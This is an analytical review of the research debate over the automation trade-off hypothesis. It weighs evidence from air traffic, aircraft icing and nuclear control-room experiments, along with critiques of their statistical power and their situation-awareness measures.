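Metzger and Parasuraman's study of controllers supports the hypothesis better than its row of zeros suggests. They gave experienced controllers a conflict aid that was reliable in one experiment and inaccurate in another. The reliable aid improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. With the inaccurate aid, controllers were worse at detecting one particular conflict than when they worked by hand.

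Endsley reports 20 controllers and a p-value of .01 for the improvement. If the comparison was between manual work and the aid, a significant improvement should give a tau of 1 for routine performance, not the zero in the table. The zero for workload is also hard to reconcile with the reported reduction. Conflicting measures might have cancelled out in the merged rankings, but Onnasch and colleagues do not say that they did. Changing only the controllers' routine value to 1 would raise the average for the four experiments from .05 to .30. That is still below the student average, but the contrast is much less striking.

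The zero for SA may have a different explanation. Endsley points out that Metzger and Parasuraman did not measure SA, so Onnasch and colleagues may have used the controllers' performance on the conflict instead. Endsley gives a p of .14 for that comparison, which would produce a zero. The same result might explain the zero for return-to-manual performance.

Endsley adds that the less reliable condition always came last. If practice improved the controllers' performance, this order would have made the imperfect aid look less harmful than it was. The evidence is still weak (p = .14), but it comes from a larger group of real experts and deserves more weight than the trends in the drone experiments. It suggests that an imperfect aid can make controllers miss a conflict, but because the comparison is between having an aid and having none, it cannot show whether a more automated aid would make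 them miss more.

### Wrong advice about ice

The strongest evidence of harm in the four experiments comes from the icing experiment, which Endsley's reply leaves out. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002), which Sarter also co-wrote, reviews the programme that was developing the aid. Ice can build up on the wings or on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back of the aircraft, and a pilot needs to know which before choosing a response. In a survey by the programme, 93% of the 386 pilots who replied said they detected ice mainly by looking for it. But pilots cannot see the tailplane, and at night they may not see the ice at all.

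Sarter and Schroeder randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was and left the response to the pilot, and one had a command display that recommended what to do. The status display corresponds to information analysis and the command display to action selection, so the command display has the higher DOA. Each pilot flew 20 approaches to landing in a simulator that moved and shook like an aircraft affected by ice. Eight approaches had ice on the wings, eight had ice on the tailplane and four had no ice. The aids' information was correct 70% of the time.

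Pilots with either display handled the ice better than pilots without one when the information was correct, but worse when it was wrong. Bragg and colleagues report how often the aircraft stalled, or lost lift because air no longer flowed smoothly over its wings or tailplane. It stalled in 30% of cases without a display, 18% with a display that gave correct information, and 89% with a display that gave wrong information. These figures do not separate the two displays, but Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information was especially harmful with the command display and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar.

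At 70% reliability, the aid may have caused more stalls than it prevented. If the stall rates with correct and incorrect advice applied to 70% and 30% of cases, pilots with an aid would have stalled about 39% of the time overall, compared with 30% for those without one. At the same stall rates, the aid would have to be right about 83% of the time to match the results without it. This is a rough guide, since pilots would probably check a more reliable aid less often, which could make each error more dangerous.

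None of this harm appears in the table. The icing aid sometimes gave wrong information but never stopped completely, so the result did not belong in the return-to-manual column. Onnasch and colleagues could have counted following wrong advice as a sign of poor SA, but the only value they recorded for the experiment was the 1 for routine performance. If they had scored performance with wrong information in the same way, and all three groups had differed significantly, tau would have been −1.

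Jamieson and Skraaning's table describes the icing experiment as a test of commercial pilots in complex scenarios, so by their own standard it is some of the most relevant evidence in the meta-analysis. Taken together, the results with correct and incorrect information look like the predicted trade-off. Both displays helped when they were right, and the more automated one did more damage when it was wrong. The table shows only half of this result because some of its cells are blank.

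The experiment supports only part of the hypothesis, however, because the pilots had little chance to fall out of the loop. The aid was wrong in almost a third of cases, and the pilots were flying the aircraft and dealing with ice on most approaches, not monitoring a machine for hours. The harm probably came from acting on wrong information under time pressure. Sarter and Schroeder therefore recommend status displays for dangerous work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues still see a use for commands in an emergency such as a stall, when the pilot has to respond at once.

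## The nuclear control room experiment and its null results

The 2014 meta-analysis contained only one value for how experts performed after their automation stopped working, the zero from the air traffic controllers. Jamieson and Skraaning studied a second group of experts, licensed nuclear operators, in an experiment published online in July 2019 and in print in June 2020. Critics of its null results argue that the experiment was too small and too unlike the situation the hypothesis describes to reveal any harm.

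### Eight crews and a stuck valve

Nuclear operators follow written step-by-step instructions, called procedures, for tests, faults and emergencies. Hall, Boring and colleagues note in *A Comparison of Three Types of Computer-Based Procedures* that the industry has historically kept these on paper and that moving them to computers could reduce human error. The computer's share of the work can vary widely. It can keep the crew's place in the procedure, show the plant readings a step calls for, check whether the conditions for the next step hold, or operate the equipment.

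Jamieson and Skraaning compared four versions of a computerised procedure system, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation. Eight licensed three-person crews each used all four versions in a full-scope simulator. This let the researchers compare each crew with itself, so a generally slow crew did not make any one version look worse.

The data are much older than the publication. In a set of slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) date what is evidently the same experiment to 2002. They ranked the four versions using the stages of automation from Parasuraman and colleagues and an engineering standard from 2011, so they must have done the ranking years after the experiment. Wickens and colleagues point out that nobody originally planned the experiment as a test of the trade-off hypothesis. That does not invalidate the results, but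 it helps to explain why the researchers lacked one of the measures they needed.

In a 2024 rejoinder to their critics, Jamieson and Skraaning described the scenario in detail. It had three phases, all involving the system that relieves excess pressure in the plant.

1. The crew carried out a routine test of the relief system, which took about 30 minutes. They opened and closed 16 pilot valves, small valves that control larger ones, and then checked that every relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open. The right response was to shut a block valve, a second valve coupled to the stuck one. This phase gave the crew a chance to notice the fault.
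2. A disturbance elsewhere in the plant then brought the relief system into use. With one relief valve stuck open, the crew had to shut the block valve quickly to prevent a rapid fall in temperature and a loss of coolant.
3. Finally the reactor tripped, or shut itself down automatically. This activated the relief system again, and the crew again had to shut the block valve as soon as possible.

The scenario had four variants, each with a different stuck valve and a different disturbance in the second phase: an electrical failure that closed a valve near the turbine, a leak that shut off the steam line, a leak in the turbine hall, or the loss of a cooling pump. The researchers randomly assigned the variants to the four DOAs. When the procedure system signaled the relief valves to close, one stayed open, and the system could not go on to the next step.

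The slides list no effect of DOA on response time, workload or task performance, which the researchers scored with a Halden system called OPAS. As DOA increased, SA rose, but operators rated their cooperation with the automation and their understanding of the procedure as worse.

Jamieson and Skraaning drew both a cautious and a stronger conclusion from these results. In their abstract, they write that the experiment adds to the evidence "challenging the applicability" of the hypothesis to complex work. They call for more research and advise practitioners to be cautious about extending predictions from simple to complex work. But in the body of the paper, they write that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems", and Wickens and colleagues object mainly to that sentence. The cautious conclusion depends only on a lack of good evidence for the hypothesis in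 complex work, which even its defenders partly concede. The stronger conclusion should rest on evidence that the predicted harm is absent or too small to matter.

### What eight crews could detect

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size is real. Wickens and colleagues suspected that eight crews gave the experiment too little power, and argued that researchers who base claims on a null result must show that they had enough power. Endsley made the same objection in 2024.

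Suppose that crews respond more slowly with the most automated version than by hand, and that this slowdown varies between crews with a standard deviation of 60 seconds. With eight crews, a t test at the 5% level would have an 80% chance of detecting an average slowdown of about 70 seconds, but less than a one in four chance of detecting an average slowdown of 30 seconds. The 60-second figure is invented, but the proportions hold for any such comparison with eight crews.

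Suppose the eight crews showed no average difference. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, would still run from 50 seconds faster to 50 seconds slower. The result would be as compatible with a 40-second delay while coolant escapes through an open valve as with a 40-second improvement, so a nonsignificant result is not by itself evidence of no effect.

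The questionnaires probably had more power than the performance measures. In the slides, the statistics for the operators' ratings have 63 degrees of freedom, which fits 22 people who each used four versions. Eight crews would give only 21. With 22 people, the 70 seconds in the example would shrink to about 38, though members of the same crew share experiences and are not fully independent. This makes it less surprising that the experiment found significant changes in what operators reported but none in what crews did. The null result for workload also came from ratings, so if the researchers analysed it by operator too, it is more informative than the null results for performance.

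Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledged that statistical power may have been "on the weaker side" for response time and task performance. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), their reply to Wickens and colleagues, they added two test scenarios from the same series of experiments and reported a power of .94 for the enlarged dataset. The effects of degree of automation were again nonsignificant (p = .78 for response time and p = .70 for task performance). This reanalysis is the best reply to the objection about sample size, but Endsley's 2024 critique does not address it.

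If DOA made no difference, half of all such experiments would give a p below .5. The p-values of .78 and .70 therefore mean that the averages for the four DOAs were closer together than chance alone usually leaves them. Endsley complained that Jamieson and Skraaning gave no trend data, but the p-values rule out a strong trend. Even if the entire difference between the four averages had been a steady decline, a test for a steady trend would have given a p of about .3 for response time and just under .25 for task performance.

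The .94 is harder to interpret, because power always refers to an effect of a particular size. Jamieson and Skraaning rightly reject calculating power from the observed effect, since that merely restates the p-value and always gives a low figure for a nonsignificant result. Their .94 must therefore rest on an effect size that somebody chose. In a simple comparison of two conditions, a sample with a 94% chance of detecting a difference of 0.8 standard deviations has only about a 40% chance of detecting one of 0.4. The reanalysis makes large effects of DOA unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against moderate ones.

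The extra scenarios also may not have involved extra crews. Running more scenarios per crew shows more precisely how those crews respond to automation, but if crews differ widely, it does not help much in predicting how others would respond. Licensed crews are hard to recruit, and the Halden researchers have since moved towards smaller studies. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes new simulator experiments on automation failure that test operators one at a time. Three operators then provide three results instead of one, but the experiments leave out teamwork.

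Jamieson and Skraaning also defend the sensitivity of their methods. In the slides, they mention the possible criticism that differences between the scenario variants inflated the error term (the random variation against which a test compares an effect). They reply that other experiments in the same laboratory used very similar methods and found the expected effects. In 2024 they added that their study of transparent automation, from the same setting, had won the journal's best article award, whereas their DOA study had attracted three critiques. They found the contrast confusing, but low power is a more direct threat to a study that reports no effect than to one that reports an effect. The other experiments show that the laboratory can detect some effects, but this is less reassuring if the effects of DOA would be smaller.

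### Learning across four scenarios

Every crew faced a stuck relief valve four times. Endsley argues that after the first one, the crews can hardly have been surprised by the others, and that this learning could have hidden an effect of the degree of automation. Endsley adds that with four conditions and eight crews, the experiment could only partially balance the order of the conditions.

Jamieson and Skraaning had randomised the order separately for each crew. They reply that this satisfies the assumptions of their design, and they are right that it prevents a systematic bias towards any one DOA. But random orders can be unbalanced in a small sample. On average, a given version would come first for two of the eight crews, but by chance it would come first for at least four about one time in nine, and for none one time in ten. A Latin square, a set of orders in which each version appears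 equally often in each position, would have fitted eight crews exactly. Jamieson and Skraaning concede that a method of this kind would have been good practice, though they say such methods also have drawbacks.

The researchers also reply that the crews did not simply learn the answer. If they had, every crew would have shut the block valve promptly from the second scenario on. Some crews discovered the solution, some took less productive approaches, and some never solved the problem. Crews also differed in when they applied the solution, whether they applied it again in later scenarios, and how long they took.

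This is a good answer to the charge that the task became too easy, but it also complicates the null results, because all that variation is noise in a comparison between DOAs. A crew that works out the block valve in its second scenario will do better in its third and fourth, whichever version of the procedure system it is using. Randomisation spreads these gains across the four DOAs, but unless the analysis accounts for order, they still add scatter and make a real effect harder to detect.

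The repetition also limits which failures the results apply to. In a 2024 comment on the dispute, the psychologist Shayne Loft notes that people often detect a first automation failure poorly and later ones better, and that most experiments, including this one, present several failures in a session. The Halden crews had a test phase in which to find the faulty valve before the plant needed it, unlike the operators Bainbridge worried about. To study only first encounters with a failure, the researchers would have had to discard three quarters of their data, leaving about two crews for each DOA.

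### The missing measure of routine performance

The trade-off hypothesis includes a prediction about routine performance, and Jamieson and Skraaning state in their 2020 paper that they had no measure of it. Wickens and colleagues correctly conclude that the experiment cannot fully evaluate the hypothesis, but how much this matters depends on what "the harder they fall" means.

Suppose a crew completes a task in 60 seconds by hand and 30 seconds with automation, but needs 90 seconds either way when a fault occurs. The fault adds 30 seconds to the manual time and 60 seconds to the automated time, so performance drops further from its routine level with automation. A null result for failure performance could therefore be what the hypothesis predicts, but researchers could see this only if they also measured routine performance.

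However, the meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues tested whether people performed worse after a failure at higher DOAs, rather than measuring the drop. Jamieson and Skraaning tested the same thing. This question also matters most to a designer, because if automation saves 30 seconds in normal operation and does not worsen performance after a failure, there is no trade-off to worry about.

A measure of routine performance would also have helped check whether the four versions differed enough to matter. Workload did not fall in this experiment, so the process that is supposed to take operators out of the loop may never have started. The lack of a drop in workload still counts against the hypothesis, but it weakens the null result for failure performance, because operators whom automation has not relieved of any work have little reason to stop watching. The operators' ratings did change sharply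 between versions, so they noticed some differences.

Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 table comparing this experiment with the four earlier ones has a zero for it under routine performance and a blank under return-to-manual performance. The slides from the same year have the same entries. If the experiment did not measure routine performance, the zero cannot be a result for routine performance.

The zero from 2018 and the null result from 2020 probably describe the same task performance under different labels. Jamieson and Skraaning followed the method of the meta-analysis for their 2018 table. The procedure system never stopped completely, so the crews' performance would have gone under "routine" rather than "return-to-manual". In the 2020 paper they treated the stuck valve as the failure, a choice that Wickens and colleagues dispute. Someone may instead have put the zero in the wrong column.

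Either way, the crews' task performance did not measurably depend on DOA. If that performance is treated as routine, the result counts against the claim that more automation helps when it works, and if it is treated as performance during failures, the result counts against the claim that more automation hurts when something goes wrong. The same measurements cannot count against both claims, so a reader who takes the 2018 zero as evidence about routine performance should not also take the 2020 result as evidence about failures.

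### What would refute the hypothesis

Endsley and the Halden researchers also disagree about whether a few contrary experiments could refute the trade-off hypothesis. Endsley argues that they could only if the hypothesis were deterministic. Automation works well much of the time, and people often catch its mistakes. Endsley takes the hypothesis to mean that a higher degree of automation makes people more likely to be out of the loop, and that many other conditions also affect this likelihood.

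Endsley names several conditions that might have protected the Halden crews:

- The crews were working through a checklist. Earlier experiments by Endsley and Kaber found that high levels of automation did more harm in tasks that need continuous control or have people queue up work in advance.
- They had no competing tasks to draw their attention away.
- The display may have been transparent enough to keep them informed, which can reduce or remove the harm.

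Jamieson and Skraaning call the point about competing tasks "grossly incorrect". They write that operators in a realistic scenario keep watching for new deviations while they diagnose and fix several problems that develop in parallel. They had not described this in enough detail in 2020 for readers to know it. Still, competing work inside the control room may not have the same effect as a competing task unrelated to the automation. Someone who watches the whole plant while the computer runs a procedure may well notice the consequences of a stuck valve that someone busy with a different job might miss.

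They also reply more generally that the hypothesis was stated as universal. It predicts what happens as DOA rises, with no exceptions for checklists or good displays, so they tested for an overall effect of DOA and did not find one. They think its supporters can rescue it either by producing the predicted effects in realistic settings or by revising it to specify where it applies.

Although the hypothesis is probabilistic, an experiment with enough crews could contradict it, because a claim about probabilities implies something about averages. One crew that copes well with a highly automated system does not disprove it, just as one smoker who lives to 95 does not disprove that smoking causes cancer. This experiment had too few crews to contradict the hypothesis.

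The list of conditions is a more substantial defence. Most of the conditions come from experiments that predate the dispute, so Endsley did not invent them to explain away a bad result. If they are right, though, a designer cannot know what to expect from DOA alone. A hospital choosing between two infusion pumps would also need to know whether nurses adjust the dose continuously, what else they have to do and what the pump displays. Jamieson and Skraaning reach a similar practical conclusion, arguing that universal predictions from DOA are unreliable in complex work. The remaining disagreement is about what to assume for an untested system. Endsley would expect more automation to increase the risk, while Jamieson and Skraaning would make no prediction.

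A more precise hypothesis would make the argument easier to settle. Vicente and Torenvliet argue in *The Earth is spherical (p < 0.05)*, a review of the limits of common statistical methods, that strong predictions are preferable to weak ones. "Failure performance declines with DOA" is a weak prediction because no experiment can rule out a very small decline. An experiment could clearly refute a stronger prediction, such as that crews using a certain kind of procedure system will take at least 30 seconds longer to isolate a stuck valve.

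### Weighing evidence for no effect

Jamieson and Skraaning see no reason to dismiss null findings as uninformative, partly because they suspect that the effects of DOA outside the laboratory are trivially small. An ordinary significance test cannot confirm that suspicion, because it can only reject the hypothesis of no effect, not support it. Loft therefore proposed that researchers use Bayes factors in new experiments and in reanalyses of existing experiments that had expert participants.

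A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. In favour of no effect, it is

BF = P(data | no effect) / P(data | effect)

A value of 1 means that the data were equally probable under both hypotheses, and a value of 10 means that they were ten times as probable if there was no effect. On the scale Loft cites, a value above 3 is weak evidence, above 5 moderate, above 10 strong and above 100 very strong. Values below 1 favour an effect in the same way. The value can therefore distinguish evidence that automation does no harm from a lack of evidence either way, which a p-value of .70 cannot do.

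This example uses the invented crews again. Their slowdowns have a standard deviation of 60 seconds and average 5 seconds in the experiment. The table gives the Bayes factor in favour of no effect, treating the standard deviation as known.

| Slowdown predicted by the trade-off hypothesis | 8 crews | 32 crews |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 40 seconds | 3.8 | 207 |

With eight crews, the data provide weak evidence against a 40-second slowdown and almost none against a 15-second one. With 32 crews and the same average, a 40-second slowdown becomes very hard to believe, but a 15-second one is still nearly as plausible as no slowdown. A t test would give a nonsignificant result in both cases, so it would not show how much stronger the larger experiment's evidence is against a 40-second slowdown.

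Jamieson and Skraaning worry that the initial beliefs this method requires can be highly subjective and lead to ambiguous results, so that researchers would replace one broken method with another. Part of this worry does not apply, since a Bayes factor does not depend on how plausible anyone thought the trade-off hypothesis was beforehand. But it does depend on how large an effect the hypothesis is assumed to predict, and the table shows how much that assumption can matter. Researchers can deal with this by reporting the result for several effect sizes, including the smallest delay that plant engineers would consider dangerous. For the Halden data, that would require the average response time at each DOA and the variation between crews, and it would show whether the enlarged dataset rules out a dangerous delay or only a very long one.

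## Whether situation awareness rose with automation

In the nuclear experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning also found that SA rose significantly with the degree of automation, whereas the trade-off hypothesis predicts that it falls. In 2024 they described the rise as a linear trend (p = .01) that accounted for 30% of the variation in SA scores. A small sample can hide a fall but does not alone explain a rise, so critics mainly question whether the scores measured SA at all.

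The 30% needs some care. In their slides, Jamieson and Skraaning give an effect size of .30 next to a different test, of whether the four versions of the procedure system differed in any way (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = .05). The usual effect size for such a test is partial eta squared, the effect's share of the variation after setting aside stable differences between people:

η² = (F × df₁) / (F × df₁ + df₂)

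Here df₁ and df₂ are the two degrees of freedom, 3 and 63. The formula gives .11 for SA, not the .30 on the slide, although it correctly reproduces the slide's other two effect sizes. The .30 therefore probably belongs to the linear trend. With 22 operators, a trend of that size would have a p of about .007, which rounds to the published .01. The effect size reflects how consistently the operators' scores rose as well as how far, so a tiny rise shared by almost every operator would also produce a high figure.

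The p-value may also be too low, because the 22 operators worked in eight crews. If the scores of crew members always rose and fell together, the experiment would have only eight independent results, and a trend with the same effect size would have a p-value of about .13. The correct p-value is probably between the two. The evidence that the scores rose is reasonable but doesn't rule out chance.

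### How the questionnaire works

The SA scores came from the Important Parameter Assessment Questionnaire (IPAQ), which researchers and plant experts at Halden developed. After each scenario, operators rated how important each of eight process parameters, such as pressures and temperatures, was to the way the scenario had unfolded, from 1 (unimportant) to 6 (very important). The researchers reduced each rating to "important" or "unimportant" and scored whether it matched the experts' earlier judgment.

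The table shows how one operator's score might be calculated. The parameters and ratings are invented, and a parameter rated 4 or more counts as important.

| Parameter | Experts' judgement | Operator's rating | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor pressure | Important | 6 | Yes |
| Reactor water level | Important | 5 | Yes |
| Reactor water temperature | Important | 3 | No |
| Relief valve position | Important | 4 | Yes |
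| Generator output | Unimportant | 1 | Yes |
| Turbine vibration | Unimportant | 2 | Yes |
| Feedwater tank level | Unimportant | 4 | No |
| Control rod position | Unimportant | 2 | Yes |

The operator agrees with the experts on six of the eight parameters and scores 75%. Someone who guessed at random would average 50%.

Jamieson and Skraaning explain that subtracting the operators' ratings from the experts' gave misleading results. Suppose the experts had rated both reactor pressure and water temperature as 4. The operator in the table is two points away on pressure but still recognises that it matters. The same operator is only one point away on temperature but dismisses a sign that the plant is cooling too fast. Scoring by agreement counts the second error as the serious one, but the scale is coarse, since each operator's score can change only in steps of 12.5 percentage points.

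The score also depends on the experts being right. If another expert judged the feedwater tank to be important, the same operator would score 87.5%. *Inter-rater reliability of query/probe-based techniques for measuring situation awareness* (Lau, Jamieson and Skraaning, 2014) similarly argues that when SA measures use experts to evaluate operators' actions and the state of the plant, researchers need to check how well the experts agree, because human judgement varies.

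### Knowing what matters and knowing what is happening

The best-known alternative is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers freeze a simulation at unpredictable moments, blank the displays and ask participants about the situation. In the nuclear scenario, they might ask whether a particular relief valve is open, what that means for the plant and how the temperature will change. They compare the answers with the simulator's data or with experts' answers.

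Wickens and colleagues object that IPAQ does not test this kind of knowledge. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. A nurse would call blood pressure very important even after an hour without looking at the monitor. They therefore suspect that IPAQ partly measures general knowledge of the plant.

That is a good reason to doubt that the scores measured SA, but it does not explain why they rose. Each operator used all four versions of the procedure system with much the same plant knowledge, which could raise all four scores but would not raise them more at a higher DOA. If the trend was real, differences between the versions must have changed the answers. The more automated versions may have improved SA by leaving operators more time to follow the plant. They may also have raised scores without improving SA, by drawing attention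 to the readings the system was checking, so that operators learned which parameters mattered without keeping track of their values.

Endsley's main objection is that operators may have worked out what had gone wrong by the end of a scenario, so a good score at that point does not show that they understood it when they needed to act. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the stuck valve kept causing trouble throughout the scenario, so operators did not have to recall an isolated event. They also cite Endsley's own view that experts keep updating their picture of a situation as they work.

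This reply deals with forgetting better than with hindsight. A crew that understood the fault after two minutes and a crew that understood it after 40 could get the same score. Because the fault recurred, slower crews also had more chances to catch up before the questionnaire. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Endsley found that SAGAT detected the expected difference in SA in 85.5% of 152 studies. The figure rose to 94% among the 64 studies that used the technique as intended, a group that excluded studies where the questions came only at the end. Endsley developed the technique, and the figures depend on the expected differences being real, but they suggest that the timing of the questions matters.

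The Halden researchers avoided freezes because they worried about disrupting the crews' work. *Physiological measurement of situation awareness* (Festa, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which Endsley co-wrote, notes that the need to freeze a simulation restricts SAGAT's use in real-world settings. But the nuclear experiment took place in a simulator, where freezing is possible. In Endsley's meta-analysis, none of the 11 studies that looked for harm from SAGAT's freezes found any. The worry is still reasonable, because a pause could affect how three people work through a developing fault together, but it is not a strong argument for waiting until the end.

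### Evidence for the questionnaire

Endsley also calls IPAQ unvalidated, because no other published study had used it and its developers had described it only in internal documents. *Supplemental material for The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) includes the experiment's scales and instruments, but publishing IPAQ does not validate it.

Jamieson and Skraaning answer that nobody has adequately validated any SA measure for process control. Endsley's meta-analysis gives them some support, since it included only four studies that used SACRI, a version of SAGAT for control rooms, and SACRI detected the expected difference in three of them. However, the lack of a well-tested alternative is not evidence that IPAQ is valid.

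The more direct evidence comes from another Halden experiment, on teamwork and task management. According to the Jamieson and Skraaning slides, IPAQ scores there changed when the scenario changed. This shows that the questionnaire is sensitive to something in the situation, but not that it measures how well operators are following it.

The researchers also cite an earlier Halden measure, the Visual Indicator of Situation Awareness (VISA), which used eye tracking to measure how much attention operators paid to the parts of the displays that experts considered important. In two studies, VISA scores correlated with SACRI scores at −.52 and −.53. The correlations are presumably negative because a low score is good on one of the measures. Analysing the eye movements by hand took too much work, so the researchers designed IPAQ to keep the focus on important parameters without eye tracking.

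The correlations are respectable, but they support VISA, not IPAQ. Operators can learn a gauge's current value by looking at it, but they may later rate a gauge as important without ever having looked at it. Researchers could test IPAQ by giving it and SACRI to the same crews and checking whether the scores agree.

Different measures of SA might well not agree. Salmon's *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems* compares three ways of measuring SA during a planning task. The three sets of scores did not correlate significantly with one another, and only the freeze-probe scores correlated with performance. The results raised doubts about post-trial ratings and interviews. IPAQ has an answer key, so it is not a self-rating of SA, but it is also given after the trial.

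A freeze probe can also miss part of what a control room crew needs to know. *Evaluating situation awareness in the control room*, a conference paper from Halden, notes that existing freeze-probe techniques concentrate on trends in process parameters. It describes a new measure that also covers safety functions and the main plant systems. In a test, crews' grasp of the safety functions and of the main parameters changed differently over a scenario. More automation could therefore improve one kind of awareness and worsen another, which a single SA score would not show.

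The crews' performance cannot settle what IPAQ measured either. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate positive association between SA and task performance, so crews in the nuclear experiment might have been expected to respond better to the stuck valve if their SA really rose. They did not measurably do so, but a modest rise in SA would probably improve performance only slightly, and a study of eight crews could easily miss the improvement.

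Jamieson and Skraaning add that their critics apply a double standard, because the 2014 meta-analysis used much less direct signs of SA. The complaint is fair, because if IPAQ is too indirect to show that SA rose, following a machine's wrong advice is also weak evidence that SA fell.

### Overlapping confidence intervals

Endsley also doubts the SA result because the 95% confidence intervals for the four versions overlap a great deal. This objection is mistaken because the width of each interval partly reflects that some operators score higher than others whichever version they use. When every operator uses all four versions, a comparison between versions removes those differences.

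Suppose that 22 operators average 60% with one version and 65% with another, and that scores within each version have a standard deviation of 15 points. The intervals run from about 53 to 67 and from 58 to 72, so they overlap heavily. What matters is how much each operator's score changes, and the standard deviation of those changes is

s(change) = s × √(2 × (1 − r))

where s is the standard deviation within each version and r is the correlation between operators' scores with the two versions. If r is .8, the changes have a standard deviation of about 9.5 points. The interval for the average change then runs from about 1 to 9 points, which excludes zero. If r were zero, it would run from about −4 to 14, and the same 5-point difference would not be significant.

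Jamieson and Skraaning are right to rely on the trend test, because two means can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap somewhat. This is true even when the means come from separate groups of people.

### How automation could push awareness either way

Endsley argues that even a real rise in situation awareness (SA) would barely weaken the hypothesis. Automation can free people's attention, letting them take in more of the situation, at least at first. Endsley cites two studies in which SA rose at higher levels of automation: *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* and one by Ma and Kaber (2005). Endsley also lists six in which it fell, including those by Endsley and Kiris and by Manzey and colleagues.

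Whether situation awareness rises with automation may depend on what people do with the attention it frees. A nurse with a self-adjusting pump could use the extra time to study the patient's readings or to look after someone else. In several of the experiments Endsley cites, the benefit disappeared when participants had a second task. People also tend to become less engaged over time and give more attention to other work, especially when the automation is reliable and they trust it.

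Automation could also lower SA through the generation effect, since people remember less of what they have not worked out themselves. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review, describes an experiment by Marquez and Cummings in which participants used either a route they had planned or one the computer proposed. They performed better with the computer's route but had significantly lower SA.

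It is unclear whether freed attention explains the nuclear result. The operators did not report a lower workload at higher degrees of automation, which seems to count against this explanation. However, Loft points out that experts manage their workload by choosing how to work. The operators may have spent the time they saved on watching the plant, which could raise situation awareness and leave workload unchanged. Eye tracking could have tested this, but IPAQ has no record of where the operators looked.

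Endsley thinks the crews in the experiment had no competing tasks, and that a rise in situation awareness is fairly consistent with this. Jamieson and Skraaning reject that description of the crews, and if they are right, situation awareness rose in conditions where Endsley would expect the benefit to disappear. If Endsley is right, the prediction that situation awareness declines with the degree of automation needs an exception for people with little else to do.

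A similar type of automation had a different result in an experiment on space exploration. In *Effect of Automating Procedural Work on Situation Awareness and Workload*, Schreckenghost, Holden and colleagues (2023) had 27 people carry out electronic procedures in a simulated planetary habitat. The participants did every step by hand, shared the steps with the automation or supervised while it did them. They answered questions about the situation during the task, which avoids the problem of hindsight. Workload was highest with manual work and lowest with supervision. Schreckenghost and colleagues had expected SA to fall as automation increased, but neither the speed nor the accuracy of the answers differed significantly.

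Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed an earlier experiment on automated nuclear procedures, which found no effect on SA either. Of these three experiments on procedures, one found a rise in SA and none found a fall. This is some evidence against a large loss of SA in this kind of work, but little evidence that a rise is typical.

An average can also hide dangerous lapses. Endsley suggests that automation makes SA more variable, improving it when people make an effort and worsening it when they are busy or distracted. Suppose a nurse who sets each dose by hand knows the patient's current state 80% of the time. With a self-adjusting pump, the figure is 95% in quiet hours and 60% in busy ones, and there are two quiet hours for every busy one. Average awareness rises to about 83%, but the nurse is now twice as likely to be unaware of the patient's state when a fault occurs in a busy hour. IPAQ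 produces one score for a whole scenario, so it could miss a change like this.

### The operators' own ratings

Operators' IPAQ scores improved at higher DOAs, but they rated their cooperation with the procedure system as worse and reported more of the difficulties that researchers associate with being out of the loop. Both of these effects were larger than the effect on SA. In the slides, partial eta squared is .41 for cooperation and .20 for out-of-the-loop difficulties, while the same formula gives .11 for SA.

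Wickens and colleagues argue that Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings too little weight, because the questions about out-of-the-loop problems addressed the hypothesis's central claim and the answers supported it. They also ask why the researchers collected the ratings if they were going to discount them. Loft agrees that the ratings matter, because experts often know when a change in their work has left them less able to handle the unexpected. On this view, the ratings could be an early warning of problems that the scenarios were not demanding enough to reveal.

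Jamieson and Skraaning accept that operators' opinions are important, but say there would be no point in running experiments if researchers simply trusted those opinions. The operators may have disliked the more automated versions because these were unfamiliar, because they had a negative attitude to automation or because they sensed what the researchers expected. Jamieson and Skraaning also note that the trade-off hypothesis makes no prediction about how well people feel they cooperate with a machine. This is true of cooperation but less convincing for the out-of-the-loop ratings, since being out of the loop is the usual explanation for the predicted harm.

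In a 2020 review, Endsley herself found that people's ratings of their own SA usually had little or no correlation with their answers to questions about the situation, and argued that such ratings reflect confidence and workload. The nuclear operators, however, rated their difficulties with the procedure, which they may have judged better than their own SA. Still, their ratings are better evidence that the automation was hard to work with than that the operators had lost track of the plant.

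The two sets of results may be compatible, because IPAQ's questions were about the plant and the out-of-the-loop ratings were about the procedure. A crew that leaves more of the steps to a computer could have more time to watch pressures and temperatures but a poorer idea of which step the computer is on and why. That crew might handle a stuck valve well but struggle if the computer skipped a step. To test this, researchers could pause the scenario and ask the operators what the plant is doing and what the procedure system will do next.

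## Aviation accidents and the meaning of automation failure

The first objection Wickens and colleagues raised to the nuclear experiment also rests on the difference between a fault in the plant and a fault in the computer. Jamieson and Skraaning varied the DOA of the procedure system, but the failure was in a relief valve. Wickens and colleagues argue that in a proper test the procedure system itself would fail, for example by becoming unavailable, suggesting a wrong step or leaving out a critical change in the relief system.

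This could explain the null results. Suppose an infusion pump is working but the tube to the patient comes loose. A nurse with a self-adjusting pump has more time to notice the tube than one who is busy setting doses, so more automation may well help. The hypothesis predicts that more automation would do harm if the pump itself gave the wrong dose. Wickens and colleagues see the stuck valve as more like the loose tube, and find it plausible that a higher DOA would make crews no worse at handling it, or even better.

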